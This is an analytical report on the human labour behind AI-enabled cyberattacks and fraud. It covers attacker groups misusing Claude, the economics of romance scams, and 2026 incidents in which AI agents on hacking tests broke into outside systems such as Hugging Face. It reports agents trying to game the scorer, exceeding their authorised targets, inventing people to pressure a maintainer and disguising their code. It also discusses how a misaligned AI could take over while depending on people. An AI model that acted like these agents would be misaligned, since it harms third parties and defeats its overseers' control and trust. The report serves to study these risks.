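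The two members of GTG-10007 whom Anthropic could describe in most detail were computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China. Their group targeted about 50 organisations. Its AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible findings in a month. People stepped in once the agents had found a way into a system. According to Anthropic, the agents surveyed organisations worldwide, but the group worked hands-on only against victims in China. Limited human attention could explain this, although the students may have had other reasons to prefer targets at home.

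GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days by repeating a method that had worked once. The criminal's stated aim was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt to get it failed. AI let one attacker try that many companies so quickly, but the additional attempts did not get past the defences.

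The hacktivist, GTG-50029, was a French speaker who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone, this person got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, then combined the stolen data with older leaks in a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. GTG-1002 got inside only a handful of its 30 targets, but it was attacking major technology companies and government agencies, which probably had much better defences.

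Several of these attackers used Claude with credentials stolen from Anthropic's customers, and the hacktivist did so for a month. This weakens the kind of monitoring Greenblatt proposed, because the user on record is another victim of the attacker.

### Which of these steps need a person

A person taking a step in these attacks does not prove that the step needed a person. Anthropic writes that people kept "the decisions that matter most to them", such as selecting targets, making money from what they found and reviewing results, but keeping a decision because it matters is a preference. An intelligence service wants particular secrets, so it will always choose its targets, but a thief who can make money from almost anyone can let a scan choose them, as the extortionist of 2025 largely did.

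In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators had to check Claude's results because it made things up. But a computer can often check whether a login works by trying it, and GTG-50020 used a workflow that retested its agents' findings before adding them to a report. Judging whether a stolen document is valuable takes more understanding, though both GTG-1002 and the Mexican attackers gave much of that work to AI as well. People still did some of this checking in 2025, but that may not last.

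The cases also give little evidence that less human involvement means more harm. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in the September report. Anthropic treats autonomy and severity as separate because, in its view, autonomy lowers the cost of each attack but leaves the possible payoff about the same. Check Point Research describes a criminal platform called Bissa Scanner, with more than 900 confirmed victims since September 2025. Claude helped the operator maintain the program and decide which victims to pursue, while ordinary software carried out the attacks. Criminals could break into hundreds of systems at once before they had AI agents, and human attention mainly limited what they did with each victim afterwards.

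### Comparing the cases

Every operation in Check Point Research's review came to light because the attackers made mistakes or because an AI company was monitoring its own service. The victims' defences discovered none of them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines and leaves nothing exposed would be missing from every account above.

This gap could make human involvement look smaller or larger than it is. Highly autonomous attacks may be easier to catch because they send a model thousands of requests, and Anthropic says that GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually exposed it. But the attackers most able to automate everything may also be the most careful to avoid monitored services.

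The cases also lack a common measure of the human share of the work. For GTG-1002, Anthropic estimated that humans did 10 to 20% of the effort. For the Mexican campaign, the available figures are counts of prompts and commands. If each prompt counts as one human action and each command as one AI action, the attackers did 1,088 of 6,405 actions, or 17%. That is within Anthropic's range for GTG-1002, but the Mexican attackers directed the AI closely, typing a prompt about every five commands, while GTG-1002's operators left Claude alone for hours and gave occasional approval.

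The table therefore compares who did each kind of work and leaves out percentages, except where a source measured something specific.

| Case | Choosing targets | Technical work | Approving steps | Using the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hackers using OpenAI's models, reported February 2024 | People | People, with AI help on research and code | People | People |
| Data extortion, reported August 2025 | One person, largely from weak systems that Claude had found | Mostly Claude | One person directed the work | Claude proposed the sums and wrote the ransom notes |
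| GTG-1002, September 2025 | People | Mostly Claude, with people checking its claims | People, at three points | Claude sorted the data, and other teams probably took over the access |
| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | People, but Claude singled out the industrial link at the water utility | Claude ran about 75% of remote commands | People, with about one prompt for every five commands | GPT-4.1 analysed the data; its final use is unclear |
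| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | People | Mostly AI, including rebuilding malicious software | People for some parts, nobody for scheduled theft | AI organised the stolen data for the group |
| GTG-50014, ShinyHunters affiliates | People, partly from scans | AI agents did nearly all of it in one large theft | People set general goals | People demanded payment |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group | People set the scope and agents widened it | Agents searched for flaws, and people joined in the break-ins | People, once agents had found a way in | AI summarised and scored collected material |
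| GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | One person | AI agents, partly without supervision | One person set the scope, and software tested the findings again | One person sought payment or a sale |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist | One person | AI agents under one person's direction | One person | One person published the data, using a service built with AI |

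## Case reports and studies of AI-assisted fraud and its workforce

Fraud requires the victim's cooperation, which can take weeks of conversation to win, whereas a hacker can often break into a network without speaking to anyone. Human attention has therefore limited fraud more than hacking. Language models could ease that limit because they are good at conversation.

### The jobs in a romance scam

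Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run romance baiting scams on an industrial scale. In these scams, a stranger befriends or courts the victim online and eventually steers them toward a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders and money launderers.

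The insiders described work divided into stages. Workers send mass messages, often pretending to have texted a wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor, skeptical or slow to reply. They write to the remaining targets every day for weeks or months, using scripts and invented life stories. Once a victim trusts them, they must hand that person to a senior specialist, who shows the victim false profits on an investment site and presses for larger and larger sums. Other staff launder the proceeds.

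In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and talked to them. The other 13%, about 39 people, closed the deals, managed the staff, laundered the money and ran the technology. Gressel and colleagues treat 87% as the share of scam labour that AI could readily take over, though the figure comes from this one division.

Suppose AI took over all the conversation and the syndicate trained all 300 people to do the work of the 39. By Amdahl's law, the syndicate could then handle about $1/0.13 \approx 7.7$ times as many victims. The ceiling is probably higher, because a fake website that serves a thousand victims can also serve eight thousand.

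Insiders said that syndicates leave the closing to their most skilled people because a mistake can waste weeks of work on a victim. The researchers expect this to continue, but the reason for it weakens as that work gets cheaper. A syndicate that had spent almost nothing on winning a victim's trust could let an AI attempt the closing and accept more failures.

### The cost of talking to the wrong people

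Scammers save labour by dropping doubtful targets early. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, analysed this in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), before chatbots could hold conversations with targets. He points out that emailing millions of people costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long exchange that somebody has to conduct. An absurd story about stolen millions puts off everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, even though many people associate the country with scams.

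Let $d$ be the share of people who would eventually pay, $G$ the net gain from each of them, and $C$ the cost of pursuing one person. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

If 1% of people would pay, targeting everyone is profitable only if the gain from each victim, $G$, is more than 99 times the cost of each failed attempt, $C$. A scammer can do better by guessing who will pay and starting with the most promising targets. Profit is highest if the scammer stops when the next targets would yield fewer than one victim for every $G/C$ failures.

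In one of Herley's examples, the gain is 20 times the cost. Given a random person who would pay and a random person who would not, the scammer can tell which is which 95% of the time. The table shows the share of potential victims that this scammer would pursue.

| How common potential victims are | Share of them the scammer pursues |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.5% |
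| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% |

When potential victims are rare, most of them escape because finding them would take too many fruitless conversations.

In a population of a million people with 100 potential victims, the original scammer would pursue six or seven of the victims and about 63 people who would never pay. Under the same model, if AI made each conversation 100 times cheaper, the scammer would pursue 68 victims and about 32,000 people who would never pay. The number of victims would rise about tenfold, while the total number of people pursued would rise more than 450-fold.

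Even if conversation cost nothing, there could be no more than 100 victims in this example. However, the model fixes the number of potential victims, and an AI that was more persuasive than a person would increase it. Syndicates would also have less reason to drop people of modest means, so they might steal smaller sums from many more people.

Cheaper conversation would also help beginning scammers. Herley imagines a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each target and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. This scammer has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At 20 cents per target, the same budget would pay for 50,000 attempts, which would yield about 50 victims at the same success rate.

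Fraud still has other costs even if talking to victims is free. Criminals may steal millions of bank passwords, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", people who move the stolen money. In romance baiting, victims send the money themselves, but the syndicate still has to launder it.

### What AI does in the scam compounds

Many of the people who talk to scam victims are themselves held captive. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Managers threaten workers who miss their quotas and trap them in debt by charging inflated prices for basic amenities. One insider reported a charge for "breathing seaside air". Each extra accomplice can normally refuse to take part or tell others about the crime, but these syndicates use violence to prevent both.

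From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from a pasted chat history. They also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. Fewer than 35% described trials of more automation, such as one worker using AI to keep several conversations going at once.

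Nobody reported a syndicate that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models. On this evidence, AI had supplemented but not replaced the workers by 2025.

The interviews could miss cases where AI has replaced workers, though. The researchers found their subjects through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and a scam that AI ran almost alone would leave few survivors to interview. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation eventually, because model prices are falling and police can raid a compound full of workers more easily than they can shut down a computer program. They also warn that automation will not immediately free the thousands of people who remain trapped.

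### A week of chatting with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment to find out whether AI could do the trust-building. They told volunteers they would be chatting with two people on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day each, for a study of online relationships. One partner was actually an AI agent, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its software delayed replies, added typing errors and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The human partners came from the first author's university and had six hours of training in scammers' tactics. Both partners kept the conversations platonic.

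Of the 32 people who started the study, 22 finished. They trusted the AI more than the human partner on a combined score from three questionnaires ($p = 0.007$), and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

The difference in installations is less certain than the difference in trust. The same people answered both requests, so its statistical significance depends on how many installed both apps, which cannot be determined from the percentages. The two-sided $p$-value would be about 0.03 if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 0.18 if nobody installed both. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some participants may also have preferred one of the apps.

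The human partners were university recruits who chatted as part of their normal work. Real scammers have months of practice, and many fear punishment if they fail. The experiment shows that an AI can match or beat briefly trained amateurs at winning trust, but not that it would beat a syndicate's experienced workers or that anyone would hand over their savings to it. However, the volunteers were probably more familiar with digital technology than typical victims, which should have made them harder to fool.

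When participants doubted that their partner was human, a simple excuse usually reassured them. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, since scam victims also tend to recognise the warning signs afterwards.

Safeguards that examine individual messages have little to detect in romance-baiting conversations, and an AI writing the friendly part of the scam may likewise have no sign that it is helping a fraud. The researchers tested three companies' content filters on 250 model-written romance-baiting dialogues. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of them, always for something irrelevant, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. One of the same filters caught 97.6% of tax scams, where the threats are explicit.

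### Dating apps with 4,700 invented people

By April 2026, an app studio based in China had gone much further than the compounds. Anthropic found that it had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run most of the profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Users bought coins in the app to pay for messages.

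The personas' conversations contained about 2.36 million messages. If Claude wrote all of them, matching its output would have taken about 234 people, each writing one message a minute for 12 hours a day, every day of the fortnight. That is nearly as many people as handled the conversations in the Myanmar division.

The studio still recruited real people for about a quarter of the profiles. These workers held live video calls and followed users on social media, which made the apps look genuine. Another model also reduced their work by suggesting three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow.

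The software automatically charged users for small purchases as they chatted, so the studio did not need the senior specialist to persuade them to transfer their savings. An attacker can therefore avoid a step that needs a person by choosing a different crime, although this one probably takes much less from each victim. Anthropic does not say how much the studio earned.

Claude mostly stayed in character. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Claude sometimes recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued playing the part. No individual exchange showed that the studio was deceiving its users for money. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared the relevant details with other companies whose models the studio used.

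Other scammers use AI only to write better. In August 2025, Anthropic described a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram that offered help with romance scams in several languages and had more than 10,000 monthly users. The chatbot advertised Claude for its emotional intelligence. Such a service helps people who speak the victim's language badly write better in it, but they still have to run the scam.

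### North Korea's remote workers

For years, North Korea has placed workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities to earn money despite international sanctions. Anthropic reported that, according to the FBI, the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes. The workers used to need years of training at elite universities, so the number the government could train probably limited the scheme.

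Anthropic says AI has effectively removed this limit. The workers it investigated seemed unable to write basic code, fix errors or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet they passed interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with holding a job, and 61% was for building the visible parts of websites and apps. Another 10% was for interview preparation.

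Anthropic inferred the workers' "complete dependency" from what they asked Claude, but a competent programmer might also ask for help with routine tasks. The case is still strong evidence that AI can replace skill in a real fraud, because the workers had to satisfy employers over a long period, while participants in most uplift experiments had to perform for only a few hours or weeks.

AI may also have reduced the attention each job requires. Anthropic thinks each worker can now probably hold several jobs at once, although it gives no count. Someone still has to apply for each job and pass the interview, and each job pays one salary, so the number of jobs the workers can get and keep limits their income, even as the models improve.

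### Losses, and what holds them down

Romance baiting was already enormous before AI could have handled most of the conversations with victims. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years, or about $19 billion a year. Much of that period came before 2024, when language models became the syndicates' main writing tool, so the total is not evidence that automation has increased losses.

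Growth in losses in later years would not establish AI's effect either, because losses can also rise when syndicates open more compounds, reach new countries or recruit more workers, and reported losses rise when more victims come forward. Victims often cannot tell whether a machine wrote to them, and the volunteers in the experiment recognised the AI only after the researchers had told them about it. Herley described widely circulated estimates of fraud victims and criminals' earnings as "little better than speculation". To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare scams that use it heavily with similar ones that don't.

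Arrest probably does little to limit the growth of scams. Authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting perpetrators, according to figures cited by Gressel and colleagues. Some experts expected the risk of arrest to restrain ransomware gangs, but it seems to be a much weaker restraint on these scammers.

The economics of fraud also limit criminals. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes those who attack ordinary internet users for money as "very constrained". Their gains are finite, their attacks cost something, and they need methods that they expect to be profitable on a large scale. Scammers also compete for victims. If AI let thousands more scammers contact the same people, each would find fewer who still had money to lose, and many people might become more suspicious of strangers.

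Harm from fraud can grow a great deal without becoming catastrophic the way a pandemic can. Victims can lose only what they own or can borrow, and their losses do not spread to other people as an infection does. Doubling the number of conversations at most doubles the number of victims, and probably adds fewer because fraudsters find the easiest targets first. The main limits on this kind of misuse are victims' money and willingness to pay, which would limit an AI that committed fraud for its own purposes just as much.

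Fraud can still help pay for something worse. North Korea spends the workers' salaries on weapons, and the escaped AI in Greenblatt's example earns money before it founds its cult. In both cases the danger depends more on what the money buys than on how much the victims lose.

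## Incidents in which AI agents caused harm with no human attacker

Every hacking and fraud case described so far had a person behind it who wanted money, secrets or damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed cases with no human attacker. AI agents taking hacking tests broke into the systems of outside organisations, or tried to, without being asked to by the staff running the tests.

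### The breach of Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to work alone and exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

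In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what the agents did next. Greenblatt also came up with the 2023 example of an escaped AI that founds a cult.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a note where other agents could find it, asking for help. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about how to fool the program that would score their answers. One agent sent the others hundreds of work assignments. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but might produce useful information for the rest.

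On 11 July hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran commands on 41 of the units that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one unit to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

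Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On 16 July it announced the intrusion and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI linked the intrusion to agents it was investigating, which had also gained administrator access to parts of its own research systems.

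Agents that could not do what the test asked kept looking for other routes, and their environment was less closed than OpenAI had thought.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of the first note, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held off submitting it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues therefore think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report mostly describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

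AI systems examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Helping other agents was a motive for 21. About 60% were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or records.

OpenAI had never turned on the check that the agents were trying to get around. Any of them could have passed by submitting the flag, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

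Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to data. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents in all the records that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

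The motive figures are less certain than the counts of messages and machines. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent records, many of them several million tokens (word fragments) long. One person would need more than 30 working years to read them all, even at one million tokens each. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them instead. This model also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They did not have time to check the motive table in detail.

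OpenAI also asked the outsiders to investigate only the days around the attack, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. It could remove non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

### Anthropic's three cases and AISI's ten runs

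After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that helped run the tests.

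Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. The fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real website. The model took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

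AISI staff ran a single hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a real maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

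AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but says that in several cases this depended on someone being alert. It had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they must not do online. An error in the instructions also led some agents to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved despite having everything they needed.

METR had already recorded 44 cases of agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

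### What people did and did not supply

In the Hugging Face case, no person chose the target, provided the hacking skill or supervised the work. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and supervised one another. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the same coordinating agent.

The limit on the number of participants also disappeared. Aum Shinrikyo could tell only a few members about its plans. At OpenAI, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began soon joined in, without being threatened or paid. This is less remarkable than 500 people agreeing would be, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model. If one copy finds a reason persuasive, most of the others probably will too.

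People supplied the tasks, network and computing power, and made the mistakes that let the attack happen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff shut the service down, but the hacking tests resumed two days later.

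The earlier calculation about copies of an AI assumed that a developer shuts them all down after the first failed attempt. OpenAI did not shut down the family of models mainly responsible until 23 July, nearly four weeks after the first alert, and then found one more version still running on 29 July. Shutting down every copy eventually worked, but too late to protect Hugging Face.

These incidents are good evidence that an AI can carry out a serious attack without a human attacker's skill or attention. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could do so without resources provided by people, because every agent ran on computers that its developer or tester paid for.

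### Misalignment, over-eagerness or accident

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their incidents differently. OpenAI's technical report calls the Hugging Face attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classes Anthropic's incidents as a malfunction caused by badly configured test environments. This entry comes from an incident monitor whose summaries are partly AI-generated.

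Others think the agent was overzealous. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and hiding information helped. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators asked whether the incidents were a publicity stunt, which seems unlikely given that a victim went to the police.

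A useful test is whether the agent would have stopped if it had known the facts. Anthropic's research model passes because it stopped once it identified its target as real. Its intrusion was mainly an accident, though it went further than Anthropic would have liked. Opus 4.7 fails because in all four runs it identified the company as real but continued, twice reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

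Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It correctly reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. This false belief explains the attack, but the model formed it on poor evidence and never reconsidered it. In the replays of AISI's incident, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not reduce the rate of attacks, so ignorance probably doesn't explain that case.

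The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were acting outside their task. Correcting their mistake about the scorer would have removed their reason to attack, but only by making the attack unnecessary. This is misalignment by the definition used here, because the agents were trying to get a pass without earning it, an aim that OpenAI did not intend and would have rejected.

Over-eagerness explains part of this. The aim came from the test, and the motives in the analysis concerned only the test, the other agents taking it and access that might prove useful. But an agent that is merely too keen to finish its own task would not sacrifice its result to help others cheat. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training that rewarded agents for working together. It also found that probing of forbidden systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model,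 which makes "outlier" a doubtful description, even though the combination of circumstances may have been rare.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence in its cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The external investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Whether more capable models did more harm

The Redwood Research article on misalignment predicted that more capable systems would be more likely to be misaligned, have more opportunities to act on it, and succeed more often when they tried. The 2026 incidents fit the last two predictions. The testers had let agents work unsupervised for days, and a weaker agent with the same inclination to cheat would not have reached Hugging Face's servers.

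These incidents provide little evidence about whether greater capability makes misalignment more likely. In Anthropic's cases, only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents in different scenarios, and that it would need more tests to conclude that more advanced models behave better.

AISI found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. But the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one early unsanctioned action could have led to several others.

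At OpenAI, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model. This model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. This suggests that the kind of training mattered more than model size. The 95% figure doesn't show how often the model's agents misbehaved, because neither report gives the number of agents of each model that started the test.

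OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they could reason for longer. This is evidence that risk rises with autonomy, even for the same model. The circumstances of use also mattered. In preliminary tests after the attack, adding the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product cut the tendency to attack forbidden systems to less than a hundredth of its previous level. This result comes from OpenAI itself and concerns a kind of misbehaviour the company already knew to look for.

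### Damage compared with human-directed attacks

So far, people using AI have done more damage than AI agents acting without an attacker. The hackers in Mexico stole tax records on a national scale, and the extortionist in 2025 used stolen files to demand ransoms. The unintended attacks exposed credentials, some private data and code, and several hundred rows of one company's database, but no agent demanded a ransom or tried to sell what it had taken.

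The difference seems to come from the agents' aims. Administrator access to Hugging Face's servers would have been very valuable to a criminal, but the agents had no use for it beyond their test. At least one of them found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided against it on ethical grounds. With the same access, a misaligned AI that wanted money or control would have had fewer reasons to stop. The modest damage therefore reflects these agents' narrow aims and is a poor guide to how much harm such access could do.

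The record is also incomplete. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, some of which dated back to April. They would probably never have learned of them if Anthropic had not searched its own files. Other developers may have similar cases in records nobody has reviewed.

In light of the attack, OpenAI also advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated hacking needs continuous human direction or is limited by the attention of individual attackers. It expects criminals to deliberately use groups of cooperating agents. Those criminals would have to keep the agents on target, but OpenAI's agents abandoned their assigned job and spent days trying to deceive the system that would judge their work. Agents that behave this way would be unreliable for a criminal who cannot check their results.

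## Whether a misaligned AI needs people, and whether it can hire or persuade them

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that people had built, powered, cooled and repaired. None of these people had to approve the attack, but it could not have happened without their work. If a misaligned AI depends on people this much, human limits might cap the harm it does, as they may for a human attacker.

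### What keeps an AI running

Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote a January 2026 post about "self-sufficient" AI, meaning AI systems that control enough machinery to keep making copies of themselves if every person suddenly died. To stay switched on, these systems would have to maintain power stations, data centres and chips. To grow, they would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips on the wafers, and put up new buildings and power stations, and every stage of this work, including the maintenance, still needs people.

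| What an AI needs | Who supplies it now |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Power station staff, fuel suppliers and the crews who repair the grid |
| Chips | Miners, wafer makers and factory workers, many of them in Taiwan |
| Repairs | Technicians who replace failing servers and mend cables |
| Laboratories | Scientists, suppliers and the staff who load and fix the machines, even in cloud laboratories |
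| Protection | Security guards, police, courts and armies |

Robots can't yet take over much of this work. An article in Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, notes that few if any robots have the agility to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee debated how soon this will change. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number shrinks.

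### Why dependence might restrain an AI

In *A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI takeover in which everybody on Earth suddenly dies. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, objects that in a society like today's, killing everyone would probably doom the AI too, because people run the power stations.

An AI has this reason to keep people alive only if its aim requires it to keep running. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case were willing to give up their own results. A system with a short-term aim might have no reason to keep the power grid working next month. The need for people also gives an AI no reason to avoid theft, sabotage or a seizure of power, since all of these leave the power stations staffed.

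Lee makes a broader case that an AI would depend on people. He expects robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs, with people hired for the rest. The remaining tasks are scattered, so a small group of people in one place could not do them. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He also points to the need for tacit knowledge, the lack of which held back Aum Shinrikyo's biologists. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

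Lee's scepticism about robots comes partly from Starship, a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. The robots worked but still have not done so, and he suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins slowed them down. A humanoid robot that breaks every week would have the same problems on a larger scale. Lee's median estimate is that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten.

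### Robots, states and people who suspect nothing

Cotra replies that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these are not very useful mainly because their control software is poor. If better AI fixes that, many robots will already be available for it to control. She expects companies to train AI on the tacit knowledge of chip workers because a shortage of chips makes doing so profitable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that physical embodiment and infrastructure will become the main bottleneck once human-level AI exists in data centres. He expects a rapid economic transformation to remove that bottleneck.

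A very capable AI might also avoid the need for conventional robots by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Cotra thinks nobody can put a very low probability on this, whereas Lee suspects it could take decades. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* takes a position between them. An AI would also not need the whole supply chain at first, because existing chips would keep working for some time. It would need electricity immediately but new chips only later.

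A misaligned AI might need people to do physical work well before it could do without them. Cotra asked Lee to imagine unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. He accepted that this could work a decade or more before robots can replace people affordably, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. He did not accept that a few thousand workers could be enough. Cotra thinks the number of workers needed is important because, once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could supply what an AI needs for a takeover.

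A misaligned AI might not need robots or defectors, because tens of millions of people already do paid work that keeps AI systems running. A power station worker cannot tell whether the electricity runs a spam filter or an AI that is plotting against people. Cotra writes that AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. A human attacker has to find each helper, but a misaligned AI in commercial use would have this workforce from the start. Its dependence on people would hold it back only if they discovered what it was doing and agreed to stop supplying it.

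A government friendly to a misaligned AI could supply it with electricity, chips, laboratories and protection, using staff who follow ordinary orders. In 2023, Greenblatt raised the possibility of an AI allying with a rogue state. The government would want something in return, probably a military advantage. It could still switch the AI off, but this safeguard might not last. Cotra describes a later stage at which every country relies wholly on an automated military, and thinks AI systems could then easily take over if they wanted to.

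### From one paid worker to a job market

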